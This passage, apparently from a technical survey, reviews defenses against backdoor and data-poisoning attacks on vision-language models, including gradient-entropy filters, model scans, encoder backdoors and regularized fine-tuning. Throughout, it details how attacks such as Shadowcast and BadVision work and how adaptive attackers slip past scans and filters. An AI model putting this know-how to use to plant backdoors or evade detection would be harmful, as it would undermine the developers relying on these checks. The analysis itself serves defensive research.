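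Spectral signatures can also fail when class labels are available. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested them on poisoned images with correct-looking labels and no visible trigger. The defender knew which class contained the 100 poisoned images and removed the 135 images with the highest scores. For most pairs of classes, this caught none of the poison, though random removal would have caught about 15. The paper attributes the failure to the similarity between the features of poisoned and clean images. Feature collision in Shadowcast relies on the same kind of similarity.

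### GradSentry: one gradient at a time

*GradSentry* avoids the need for classes by scoring each example separately. It uses the gradient of the model's output layer, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. For one example, this gradient is

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ,

where t runs over the tokens that count toward the loss, hₜ is the hidden state, pₜ holds the predicted probabilities, and eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. GradSentry keeps the first eighth of G's rows and columns and computes the 16 largest singular values σⱼ, which measure how strongly the example pushes the weights in different directions. With wⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ, the spectral entropy is

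H = −(Σⱼ wⱼ ln wⱼ) / ln 16.

H is 0 if the example's gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread equally over all 16. According to the paper, a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, whereas a poisoned one must also teach it the trigger, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The method sets the threshold at the valley between the low and high peaks in a smoothed histogram of H for the whole dataset, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley.

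The main tests used Llama-2-7B, a text-only model, and four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, words scattered over the prompt, and a biblical writing style. At a 10% poison rate, GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of trigger and dataset and reduced attack success to 0%. Its average recall was 100% at every poison rate tested from 1% to 90%. Entropies from six other language models showed a similar separation between poisoned and clean examples.

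F1 ranged from 69.74 to 99.90. The low scores all came from WebQA, where the filter discarded 8% to 10% of the clean examples. On FreebaseQA, it discarded one or two clean examples in total.

Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example and needed no earlier training run on the poison. The paper doesn't report memory use in gigabytes, but the method only has to store one number per example. Llama-2's output layer has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, so its full gradient takes about a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes per entry. The program can discard that gradient after scoring. A method that stored the reduced gradients for clustering would need about 20 GB for 5,000 examples.

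The adaptive attack added harmless sentences to the question and put part of the correct answer before the malicious text. GradSentry still detected all the poisoned data. The paper notes that a stronger attacker could choose examples specifically to lower H, but does not test this.

### What GradSentry would need for images

Every attack in these tests made the model produce the same phrase, an invitation to click a malicious link. The length of that phrase may explain much of the result. G is a sum with one term per token, and each term has only one direction, so an answer of n tokens (up to 16) has at most n nonzero singular values. Therefore

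H ≤ ln n / ln 16.

If the loss covers only the answer, as in visual instruction tuning, a six-token answer can't score above 0.65, whatever its content. Trivia answers are often just a name, while the phrase with the link is much longer, so GradSentry may partly be detecting long answers. The paper reports no test with a short false answer.

The calculation would also work on a vision-language model, since its language model has an output layer too. The developer would only have to run each picture through the encoder first. Setting the threshold would be harder, because visual instruction data mixes single-letter answers with long captions. In ScienceQA, "Backdoor Attack!" would probably stand out from answers such as "B", but a word count would find it too. In Flickr30k's captions, the clean examples would probably score higher than the poisoned ones. A wrong answer of "B" instead of "A"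 would score close to zero in either dataset.

A fair adaptation would compare examples with answers of similar length and need tests with image triggers and short false answers. It might still miss Shadowcast, whose texts are true and of ordinary length. The altered pixels can affect G only through the hidden states and predicted probabilities, and there is no obvious reason why that would spread the gradient over more directions.

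### The strongest filter tested on image-text data

There seems to be little published work on using hidden states to detect individual poisoned examples in visual instruction data. TraceGuard is the strongest filter tested directly on such data, but it uses frozen CLIP encoders instead of the hidden states of the model being trained. Li and colleagues report that, across nine attacks on vision-language fine-tuning, it caught 90% to 100% of the poisoned examples and removed 0% to 16% of the clean data.

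TraceGuard uses an example's neighbors where the older methods used its class. One of its six measures starts at example i and moves to similar images, then to examples with similar texts. It then repeats the walk in the opposite order and compares where the two walks end:

D(i) = ‖(PₓPᵧ)ᵢ − (PᵧPₓ)ᵢ‖.

The matrices Pₓ and Pᵧ hold the weights of each example's ten nearest neighbors by image and by text, respectively, and the subscript i selects the row for example i. If the image resembles one concept and the text describes another, the two walks should end in different places. This measure alone caught 90% of the Shadowcast poison at a cutoff that discarded 5% of the clean data.

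How the rankings are combined matters. Against MP-Nav, the attack related to Shadowcast, averaging all six rankings left an attack success rate of 80.50%. TraceGuard's own rule, which selects examples that several rankings agree on and then refines the selection, left 0.67%. Clean performance fell from 88.33% to 74.17%, but it fell further, to 71.17%, when Li and colleagues removed the same number of examples, including all the poisoned ones. The poisoned examples had probably taught the model something useful too.

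### EntropyScan: is this model backdoored?

A developer who downloads a fine-tuned model usually can't inspect its training data. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, compare such a model with the official version that its developers released. They show both models 200 ordinary photographs and record the first layer's attention to the image tokens. With the weights pⱼ on these tokens scaled to add up to 1, they compute

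E = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

and average it over all heads and generated tokens. Like the entropy in BYE, E is high when attention is spread out.

For each photograph, the scan standardizes E using the official model's mean and standard deviation, then takes the absolute distance from the official model's median. If the suspect model's distances exceed the official model's with an AUC of at least 0.8, the scan reports a backdoor. Because the distance is absolute, the scan can respond to attention that is unusually narrow or unusually diffuse.

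Ge and colleagues scanned 96 poisoned and 96 clean models, built from LLaVA-1.5 and the smaller Otter. They also adapted activation clustering by checking whether k-means could separate the suspect model's hidden states from the official model's.

| Attack | Poisoned models found by EntropyScan | Found by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast, false labels | 87.5% | 9.4% |
| Shadowcast, misleading descriptions | 93.8% | 0.0% |
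| ImgTrojan, two poisoned texts | 100%, 100% | 93.8%, 84.4% |
| VL-Trojan, four vision encoders | 100% each | 100% each |

EntropyScan found 97.3% of the poisoned models overall and raised no false alarms, but Ge and colleagues trained the clean models with the same settings on clean versions of the same few datasets. A harmless model fine-tuned on X-rays or scanned contracts might differ more from the official version, and they don't report testing one.

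The scan's success against Shadowcast is surprising, because that attack concerns only one concept and the scan uses unrelated photographs. The texts about that concept might explain part of the signal and part of the attack's success. The paper doesn't specify whether its clean datasets included the same texts with unaltered pictures.

Detection also depends on how much poison the model has learned from.

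| Shadowcast poison rate | Attack success | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 16.2% | 0.766 |
| 0.57% | 48.8% | 0.836 |
| 1.42% | 81.4% | 0.914 |
| 4.28% | 95.2% | 1.000 |

If these averages use the same AUC that triggers the alarm, the scan would miss many models at the lowest rate, where the attack rarely works. At 0.57%, the attack succeeds about half the time and the average is only slightly above the threshold, so some dangerous models could pass.

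In the adaptive test, the attacker controlled the training run and penalized any difference between the model's attention entropy and a clean model's. The strongest penalty reduced the average AUC from 0.906 to 0.813 and attack success from 80.9% to 70.3%. Ge and colleagues, who did not test a stronger penalty, take this as evidence of resilience, but an average so close to 0.8 suggests that some of these models escaped detection while the attack still worked most of the time.

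### A scan without an official version

HalluProbe needs no reference model. Guo and colleagues reason that training on a false answer makes its words more likely even without the trigger, though a clear picture normally hides this. They add heavy noise to a photograph and calculate a new score for each possible next token,

ℓ = (1 + λ) · ℓ_noisy − λ · ℓ_clear,

with λ = 1. This favors words that become more likely when the model can't see well. One backdoored model then described both a skier and a tennis player as a dog, the attacker's target word. The scan collects such words over 100 photographs and raises an alarm if the most common one is sufficiently far ahead of the second.

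Across three models and six attacks at a 5% poison rate, HalluProbe classified 87.5% to 97.9% of models correctly. It wrongly flagged 2 of 24 clean models for InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL, and 1 of 24 for LLaVA-NeXT. If only one model in 100 were backdoored, a false-alarm rate of 2 in 24 would make about nine out of ten alarms false. The main tests leave out clean-label attacks, so they don't show whether HalluProbe would detect Shadowcast.

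### A list of examples or a warning

| Method | What the defender needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Class labels and a model trained on the suspect data | Examples to remove |
| GradSentry | The suspect data and the starting model's weights | Examples to remove |
| TraceGuard | The suspect data and public encoders | Examples to remove |
| EntropyScan | The finished model's weights, its official version and 200 clean images | A warning about the model |
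| HalluProbe | The finished model's weights, 100 clean images and a threshold set on other models | A warning and possibly the target word |

A developer with a list of suspect examples can delete them and train the model again. A warning that the model is poisoned doesn't identify which examples to delete, and someone who downloaded the model may have to discard it. If the training data is available, the developer might find poisoned examples by searching the answers for HalluProbe's most common word, though Guo and colleagues don't test this.

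Developers can also use scans to check whether a filter worked. EntropyScan takes under five seconds per model on four graphics cards, so a developer could run it after every fine-tuning job. A clean result would be weak evidence of safety if a few dozen Shadowcast examples might have got through the filter, because the scan becomes less reliable at around that number.

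## Frozen encoders, LoRA and retraining on clean data

When a developer can't find the poisoned examples, freezing the vision encoder and training only small LoRA matrices doesn't reliably keep a model from learning them. Shadowcast, ImgTrojan and DPOison-VL all succeeded against models fine-tuned with LoRA. This restriction might still weaken an attack, and further training on clean data might remove what the model learned from the poison, but either could also lower ordinary accuracy.

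### Why a fixed encoder keeps the collision in place

Shadowcast's feature collision alters an image of a fuel light so that its encoder features are only a small distance δ from those of an engine light. If the encoder stays frozen, δ keeps the value the attacker computed throughout training. If the connector is a single matrix W, the language model's inputs for the two images differ by at most ‖W‖ · δ. Training could separate the images only by amplifying this small difference, which would lower the loss on hardly any of the training examples.

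In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, a second research group, Liu and Zhang (2025), found the same weakness. They reran Shadowcast on LLaVA-1.5 to make the model caption dogs as cats. The attack succeeded 86.0% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version and 88.0% on the 13-billion-parameter version. When they computed the perturbations from randomly chosen pictures instead of dogs, it succeeded only about 3.4% of the time on a general set of photographs. The attack therefore seems to need perturbations that target one particular concept.

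Training the encoder too could separate the features of the fuel light and the engine light, since the pictures still differ in their pixels. However, the loss pushes them apart only if the clean data contains engine lights with correct descriptions, and a small dataset may contain none. Training the encoder may also expose the model to a different attack. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes poisoned images that attack classifiers without relying on feature collision. Fine-tuning on them changes the network's feature layers until the network misclassifies the target picture.

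### How little LoRA needs to store a false answer

LoRA's correction to a weight matrix is ΔW = BA, where A has r rows, B has r columns, and r is the rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a common size in 7-billion-parameter language models, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

One false association needs even less. Suppose h is a layer's input for an engine light and v is the change in output that would lead to the answer "low fuel". The update

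ΔW = v hᵀ / ‖h‖²

produces exactly this change, because ΔW h = v. It has rank 1. Another input x of the same length receives the change v multiplied by the cosine of the angle between x and h, so an unrelated picture with a cosine of 0.1 gets only a tenth of it. Real engine lights don't all produce the same h, and the answer depends on many layers, but LoRA usually trains several directions in each of many matrices.

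The calculation shows that a low-rank update can hold the association, but not how easily training finds it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, studied this for text models. In full fine-tuning, one step on an input x changes a layer's output for another input x′ in proportion to x · x′. LoRA starts with B at zero, so its first step changes the output in proportion to

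(Ax) · (Ax′).

The layer now compares inputs using r numbers instead of thousands. If A is random, two unrelated inputs typically have a cosine of about ±1/√r after this projection, which is 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.04 at rank 512. A trigger is therefore harder to separate from ordinary inputs at low rank. For the same reason, a wrong label on one example affects more of the other examples. This explanation is simplified, since A also changes during training, but it fits what Liang and colleagues found.

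### Rank under poisoning

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, an older text model, on six classification tasks. LoRA at rank 8 resisted a backdoor with a short text trigger up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on tasks such as judging film reviews, though the two methods did about equally well on one task. Resistance weakened as the rank increased from 4 to 512.

With randomly flipped labels, by contrast, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and on the film reviews its accuracy dropped sharply at ranks below 16. Liang and colleagues recommend the lowest rank that still performs well, but only as protection against backdoors. They also used a learning rate ten times higher for low-rank LoRA than for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, so rank was not the only difference.

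Two later studies, *Poison with Style* (2026) and *AttackVLA* (2025), tested LoRA ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, and attack success rose with rank in both. *Poison with Style* attacked models that write computer code. *AttackVLA* is closer to the vision-language case because it attacked models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Performance on ordinary robot tasks also rose with rank in *AttackVLA*, so lowering the rank for safety would reduce that performance.

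By contrast, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that LoRA versions of the vision-language model LLaVA consistently complied with more harmful requests than fully fine-tuned versions, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same data, which contained a small number of harmful examples. After the researchers removed these examples and retrained the models, the two methods performed similarly. The researchers suggest that LoRA learns more effectively from a small dataset, including a small set of harmful examples.

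These results may be compatible. A backdoored model has to react to a trigger and otherwise behave normally, which is harder to learn when a low-rank update can change the weights in only a few directions. A general shift toward compliance doesn't require the model to distinguish between inputs in this way. Shadowcast is between the two, because it has no trigger but changes the answer for only one concept. No one appears to have published a test of Shadowcast at several ranks, so it is unclear whether lowering the rank would weaken the attack.

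Choosing which layers to train isn't an obvious defense either. In the ImgTrojan tests, training only four middle layers made one version of the attack more successful than the usual training did.

LoRA is nearly as accurate as full fine-tuning on simple tasks. In one comparison of text classifiers trained without poison, *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports 90.45% accuracy for full fine-tuning and 90.32% for LoRA at rank 8. Prompt tuning, which trains only a few added input vectors, reached 88.94%.

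### Why clean training can leave a trigger in place

Suppose the model has already learned the poison and the developer continues training on clean data. For a single layer, the update from clean inputs xᵢ is

ΔW = −η Σᵢ gᵢ xᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the gradient at the layer's output and η is the learning rate. If t is the part of the input that only the trigger produces, the layer's response to it changes by

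ΔW t = −η Σᵢ gᵢ (xᵢ · t).

This is zero if none of the clean inputs contains any of t. In that case, the clean examples never activate the backdoor, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model to unlearn it. In practice, the clean inputs are likely to overlap with t somewhat, and changes in other layers can also disturb the backdoor, but neither effect is guaranteed to remove it.

Experiments on language models have had similar results. In *Poison with Style*, further training on code in all the popular styles reduced the attack's success only marginally. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) starts with text models whose backdoors work more than 95% of the time and compares several ways of fine-tuning them on clean data. It finds ordinary LoRA poorly suited to removing a backdoor and proposes a regularized version. LoRA's low rank may hinder a model from forgetting a trigger as well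 as from learning one.

A clean-label attack without a trigger should, in principle, be easier to undo. Every correctly described engine light contradicts Shadowcast's false association. But the clean data would have to include engine lights, and a developer who doesn't know about the attack has no reason to add them. Xu and colleagues did not test this repair. With ImgTrojan, training on clean data reduced the success rate of one version of the attack to the level of an unpoisoned model but made another version more successful.

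### When the encoder carries the backdoor

The discussion so far assumes that nobody has tampered with the frozen encoder. Liu and Zhang consider an attacker who alters a public encoder and republishes it for others to build on. Their attack, BadVision, makes the encoder produce features like those of a picture the attacker has chosen when an image contains one faint pattern, limited to 8 gray levels. Without the pattern, the encoder behaves almost normally.

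LLaVA-1.5 with this encoder described the attacker's picture for essentially every image that carried the pattern. Its scores on ordinary images fell by an average of only 1.4 points across eight benchmarks. The same encoder also worked in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA without further preparation. Fine-tuning only the language model can't repair the encoder, because the features are already false when they reach the language model.

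Liu and Zhang therefore fine-tuned the encoder itself on 30,000 clean pictures from Flickr for three epochs, meaning three passes through the data.

| Test pictures | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 100% | 94.7% |
| GQA | 100% | 94.0% |
| VQAv2 | 100% | 93.8% |

After fine-tuning, the average was 94.17%. On COCO, the similarity between the triggered features and the attacker's picture fell from 0.850 to 0.788. The similarity is 0.286 for a clean encoder, so fine-tuning undid only about 11% of the shift. Liu and Zhang give no learning rate for this run. A higher one might have undone more of the shift, but would probably have reduced the encoder's ordinary performance further.

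Scanning the encoder with DECREE, a detector for backdoored encoders, didn't help either. DECREE flags encoders that score below 0.1, but the altered CLIP scored 0.220, almost the same as the clean one at 0.223. The simplest protection may be to download the encoder from its original publisher and compare the file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the publisher's. This wouldn't help if the publisher had trained the encoder on poisoned data.

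### Pushing CLIP's features away from the trigger

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, tried to repair a backdoored CLIP while keeping all its original weights frozen. Their method, RVPT, adds 50 trainable vectors, called visual prompts, to the image tokens in each of the later layers. It trains these vectors on a few clean, labeled pictures with the loss

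L = L_CE + α · L_FR.

L_CE is the usual classification loss. L_FR is the average cosine similarity between the features with and without the prompts, so reducing it pushes the new features away from the old ones. With α set to 2, the encoder has to lose most of what it used to represent and keep only what it needs to classify the images. A trigger doesn't help classify the images, so its influence should disappear.

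Zhang and colleagues tested RVPT on CLIP models that they had fine-tuned on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They compared it with CleanCLIP and with a linear probe, which trains a new classifier on top of the frozen encoder. Each cell gives attack success on ImageNet, with ordinary accuracy in parentheses.

| Attack | No defense | CleanCLIP | Linear probe | RVPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
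| BadNet (patch) | 82.69 (63.04) | 23.79 (57.91) | 3.05 (59.64) | 0.05 (62.76) |
| Blended picture | 98.52 (62.64) | 0.25 (57.69) | 5.52 (59.69) | 0.02 (62.36) |
| WaNet (warping) | 87.18 (62.42) | 11.10 (59.07) | 0.65 (59.66) | 0.03 (62.48) |
| BadCLIP (optimized patch) | 99.83 (61.33) | 89.70 (57.55) | 99.70 (59.33) | 2.76 (61.81) |

RVPT nearly eliminated all four attacks without a meaningful loss of accuracy on ImageNet. It used 16 images per class and trained 0.27% of the parameters in 45 minutes, while CleanCLIP needed 250,000 image-caption pairs and almost four hours.

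The small number of trained parameters doesn't explain this success. Zhang and colleagues also compared several kinds of clean training with and without the term that pushes features away. The figures are for the BadCLIP attack, with accuracy again in parentheses.

| What they trained | Without the extra term | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Visual prompts only, on a few ImageNet pictures per class | 98.14 (64.32) | 2.76 (61.81) |
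| All of CLIP, on image-caption pairs | 92.50 (54.50) | 18.23 (54.66) |
| All of CLIP, on ImageNet labels | 10.09 (60.71) | 0 (59.22) |

Training only the prompts gave the best accuracy but left the backdoor almost untouched. Full training on ImageNet labels removed most of the backdoor, but it required much more labeled data and produced a model that can recognize only a fixed list of classes.

RVPT degrades a vision-language model more than the ImageNet scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested the captions of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with a backdoored CLIP encoder. RVPT reduced attack success from 95.12% to 0%, but the BLEU score for caption quality fell from 6.22 to 4.51, compared with 7.65 for a clean encoder. They describe this as preserving clean performance, which is hard to accept when the score is 41% below that of the clean model. A caption needs colors, backgrounds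 and relationships that a classifier can ignore, and RVPT's training encourages the encoder to discard them. This may also explain why the model with the BadNet backdoor dropped from 31.47% to 16.52% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs.

RVPT probably wouldn't prevent feature collisions, because an attacker can still move the repaired encoder's features a long way with changes too small to notice. When Zhang and colleagues altered test images by up to 8 gray levels to cause errors, accuracy was 4.37% without a defense and 4.10% with RVPT.

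### Encoders that resist small changes

Adversarial training addresses this weakness directly. During training, a program alters each picture to increase the model's loss as much as possible within a limit, and the model then learns to give the right output anyway:

minimize over θ the maximum of L(f_θ(x + d), y) over ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP model called ΔCLIP in this way from the start, using web data and limiting changes to the pictures to 4 and later 8 gray levels. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They then built a LLaVA model on ΔCLIP, and trained further versions that also used altered pictures during visual instruction tuning. They compared these models with FARE, an earlier method that adapts an existing CLIP on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on general questions about photographs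 (VQAv2) and on questions that require reading text in a picture (TextVQA), before and after an attack of up to 8 gray levels.

| Vision encoder in LLaVA | VQAv2, ordinary → attacked | TextVQA, ordinary → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 71.5 → 0.0 | 37.0 → 0.0 |
| FARE | 66.4 → 20.7 | 26.2 → 4.2 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 → 41.1 | 42.7 → 17.7 |
| ΔCLIP, plus adversarial instruction tuning | 69.5 → 52.4 | 38.2 → 22.5 |

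ΔCLIP's apparent gain in ordinary accuracy here may come from its larger network and higher image resolution compared with OpenAI's CLIP. At the same resolution, ΔCLIP scored 0.7 points lower than OpenAI's CLIP on VQAv2 and 1.0 lower on TextVQA. Adding the strongest adversarial instruction tuning widened the gap to 7.2 points on each benchmark.

An adversarially trained encoder should make feature collisions harder to produce. Let D be the distance between the features of a clean fuel-light image and those of an engine-light image, and let m be the farthest that a change within the pixel limit can move the fuel-light image's features. The poisoned image's features then stay at least D − m away from those of the engine-light image. If D is 10 and m is 12, the attacker may be able to produce a complete collision. If adversarial training reduces m to 3, a gap of at least 7 remains. The attacker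 would then have to make larger, more visible changes, supply more examples, or choose concepts whose features are already close, such as two politicians in suits.

Tests on finished models give some support to this reasoning. Wang and colleagues tried to make the models output specific false messages, which, like a feature collision, requires moving a picture's features in a chosen direction. With changes of up to 4 gray levels, the attack always succeeded on models using OpenAI's CLIP and never on those using adversarially trained encoders. At 16 gray levels, it succeeded only 3.3% of the time against the most robust model. The test used just ten pictures for each of six messages.

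No one appears to have tested an adversarially trained encoder on poisoned fine-tuning data for a vision-language model. Wang and colleagues alter only the pictures that users give to the finished model. A fairly simple direct test would replace LLaVA's encoder with ΔCLIP, recompute the Shadowcast perturbations for it, and fine-tune as before. The comparison should also include the same texts with unaltered pictures, because a robust encoder can't stop a model from memorizing the texts. It also wouldn't help against a black square paired with a false answer, because that attack doesn't depend on a small perturbation.

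Adding adversarial instruction tuning to an ordinary LLaVA doesn't give the same protection. When Wang and colleagues tried this with the original CLIP encoder, the model broke down completely. This may be because an ordinary encoder represents the altered pictures as entirely different things, while the training answers still describe the originals. The training would then create many false associations like those Shadowcast plants deliberately.

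## Regularized fine-tuning: RobustIT

Freezing most of a model limits how much training can change, but the remaining weights can still learn the poison. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Robust Instruction Tuning (RobustIT), which keeps every suspect example in the training set but changes the training procedure to try to make the poison harder to learn.

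In the RobustIT setting, the vision encoder and the core of the language model stay frozen. The developer trains only the adapter, which passes image features to the language model, and the layers that convert words to vectors and back. The developer has no clean reference data and knows neither the trigger nor the false answer. The attacker may poison up to 5% of the examples but can't interfere with the training run.

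### Comparing each example with an altered copy

The first part of RobustIT, input diversity regularization, assumes that a backdoor works only if the trigger looks the same in training and in use. A small change of position, color or wording should disrupt the trigger but leave the meaning of a clean example intact. The program therefore makes a copy of each picture with slightly different colors or flips it horizontally. It also drops random words from the text or replaces them with synonyms. It then adds a penalty, called a consistency loss, for any difference between the original and the copy:

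L_c = mean ‖H(x) − H(Aᵥ(x))‖² + mean ‖W(t) − W(Aₜ(t))‖².

H(x) is the adapter's output for picture x, W(t) holds the word vectors for text t, and Aᵥ and Aₜ are the random alterations. The full loss is L + α · L_c, where L is the usual loss on the answer and α is 2 in the recommended settings.

Suppose the trigger is a red patch in the bottom right corner. To produce the false answer, the adapter has to indicate the patch to the language model, for example with a value of 3 in one entry of its output. In the altered copy of the image, the patch is orange and in the bottom left corner. The numbers below are made up, and the last column is 2 × (difference)².

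| What the adapter signals | Original | Altered copy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red patch at the bottom right | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| A red patch in either bottom corner | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A patch of any color in either bottom corner | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Nothing about the patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty discourages the adapter from relying on the patch's exact position and color, as Xun and colleagues intended. The adapter can avoid the penalty by ignoring the patch, but it can also do so by recognizing the patch in more forms, in which case the backdoor still works. The formula doesn't favor either outcome, so only an experiment can show which one training produces.

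The penalty also applies to clean pictures, where position and color may matter. An adapter that represents a picture and its mirror image identically can't tell left from right, and it may have trouble with printed words. An adapter that ignores color differences may confuse red and amber dashboard lights, which can mean different things.

### Masking the most active channels

The second part, anomalous activation regularization, is based on Xun and colleagues' observation that parts of a poisoned adapter react unusually strongly to triggers. Each visual feature vector has D entries, called channels. For a batch of B examples, each with T frames and N tokens per frame, channel d gets the importance score

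b_d = −(1/(B·T·N)) · Σ |X_d|,

where the sum runs over the channel's values for all tokens in the batch. Because of the minus sign, the most active channels get the lowest scores. A running average combines each new score with earlier ones:

g_d ← β · g_d + (1 − β) · b_d.

The mask keeps the fraction γ of channels with the highest g and switches off the others. The recommended values are β = 0.9 and γ = 0.5.

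RobustIT's formulas rank the channels by activation and switch off the more active half, even if the data is clean. Xun and colleagues describe this as suppressing activations above a learned threshold, but the formulas contain no threshold.

The averaging also hides most of a trigger's effect. If a channel has an average strength of 0.5 on clean pictures and 5 on triggered ones, its long-run average with 1% poison is only 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.545. A harmless channel with a constant strength of 0.6 would look more suspicious. At the batch size of 16 used in the tests, about 85% of batches would contain no poisoned example. The mask is therefore likely to remove channels that are strongly active on ordinary pictures, whether or not they respond to the trigger.

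The paper does not make clear how the mask enters the training step. The printed update formula adds the masked weights to the newly trained ones, which would roughly double the kept weights at every step, so the actual code must do something else.

### Results for seven triggers

Xun and colleagues tested RobustIT on Otter-MPT-1B, a model with a CLIP encoder and a language model of about a billion parameters. They trained it on MIMIC-IT, a dataset of images paired with instructions and responses, and poisoned 1% of the data in every test. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with RobustIT. CIDEr measures how closely captions match those written by people.

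| Trigger | Attack success, Flickr30k | Attack success, COCO | CIDEr, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 0.2 → 0.2 | 1.2 → 1.0 | 36.1 → 54.1 |
| BadNet (corner patch) | 13.9 → 0.0 | 15.6 → 0.9 | 35.9 → 38.2 |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 26.7 → 0.0 | 32.3 → 0.9 | 36.7 → 39.4 |
| Blended picture | 90.6 → 0.8 | 95.4 → 0.9 | 34.5 → 38.7 |
| SSBA (hidden pattern, different in each picture) | 84.8 → 0.0 | 81.4 → 0.9 | 20.2 → 35.4 |
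| FTrojan (altered frequencies) | 60.9 → 0.1 | 60.5 → 1.1 | 34.8 → 39.4 |
| TrojVQA (picture and text) | 99.0 → 0.1 | 98.6 → 0.92 | 37.4 → 38.3 |
| VL-Trojan (optimized picture and text) | 97.2 → 3.4 | 99.1 → 0.44 | 38.9 → 41.3 |

The remaining attack success rates on COCO were about the same as for a model trained on clean data, so the backdoors had essentially stopped working there. On Flickr30k, attack success was below 1% for all seven triggers when the model was given one worked example before each test picture.

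The results for the patch and the wave pattern are weaker evidence, because neither attack worked well to begin with. *BadNet* patches can be more effective at a 1% poison rate. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* reports 100% success for a patch on LLaVA-1.5 at the same rate. The small model may have barely learned the backdoor that RobustIT was tested against.

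Caption scores were higher with RobustIT in every row, but some of the numbers are odd. With RobustIT, CIDEr on Flickr30k was 54.1 after training on clean data and at most 41.3 when 1% of the data was poisoned, whereas the same amount of poison usually made little difference without a defense. On COCO, the undefended model had a lower BLEU-4 score after clean training (17.8) than after training with the patch poison (20.4). Chance differences between training runs may therefore be larger than the defense's effect on captions. RobustIT doesn't appear to harm captions, but these results don't establish that it improves them.

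The only baseline is ordinary fine-tuning. Xun and colleagues discuss earlier defenses but don't run any of them on Otter, so their results can't show whether RobustIT does better than a filter, for instance.

### How much each part contributes

Xun and colleagues also tested the two parts separately against VL-Trojan on COCO.

| Training | Attack success | CIDEr | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
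| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.92% | 69.2 | 1,206 s |
| Mask only | 7.96% | 74.8 | 1,203 s |
| Altered copies only | 3.28% | 67.1 | 1,359 s |
| Both | 0.58% | 74.4 | 1,373 s |

Either part alone stopped most of the attack. Together they added 14% to the training time, nearly all of it for the altered copies. The increase is modest because the loss compares the copies at the adapter, so the second copy doesn't have to pass through the language model. Attack success stayed at or below 2.3% when Xun and colleagues varied α from 1 to 3 and γ from 0.3 to 0.8.

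The undefended success rate of 81.92% doesn't match the 99.1% reported in the main results for the same attack and test set, and the paper doesn't explain why. The training times imply that these runs used far less than the full MIMIC-IT dataset. Three passes through its 2.8 million examples in batches of 16 would take 525,000 updates, too many to complete in 20 minutes on ordinary research hardware. The number of poisoned examples is therefore uncertain. It would be 28,000 for the full dataset but perhaps only a few hundred for a subset.

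Another test casts doubt on the explanation for the mask. Xun and colleagues varied β, which sets how much the running average depends on the past. At β = 1, the average never changes, so the activations measured during training have no effect on the mask. Attack success was still only 7.96%, compared with 6.98% at the recommended β = 0.9. The scores at β = 1 are almost identical to those in the "mask only" row above, so that row apparently describes a mask that never responded to the data. Attack success was 24.58% at β = 0.1 but 1.10% at β = 0. Such a large difference between similar settings suggests that single runs are unreliable.

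Switching off almost any large group of channels may disrupt a backdoor. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. Their method, Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), repairs an adapter after training. It uses 256 clean examples to find the channels where small disturbances do the most harm, and resets those channels to their values from before fine-tuning. They compared this with a baseline that resets the same number of channels at random.

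| Model, COCO captions | Attack success, no repair | Random channels | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, six attacks | 92–99% | 0.7–34% | 0–1.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, six attacks | 91–99% | 16–68% | 0–1.7% |

Choosing channels at random removed much of the backdoor, especially in LLaVA-1.5, but choosing them carefully made the repair far more reliable. RobustIT needs the same comparison with a random mask of equal size. Without it, we can't tell from the 7.96% whether measuring activations helps.

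Liu and colleagues also compared resetting channels with setting them to zero, which is closer to what RobustIT's mask does. In four attacks on Qwen3-VL, zeroing reduced attack success to 0% but lowered CIDEr to between 97 and 118, compared with 123 to 126 after resetting. RobustIT applies its mask during training, so the remaining channels may have had time to compensate. PSR avoids this loss of quality but, unlike RobustIT, requires the original adapter and a few clean examples.

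### A similar penalty that worked less well

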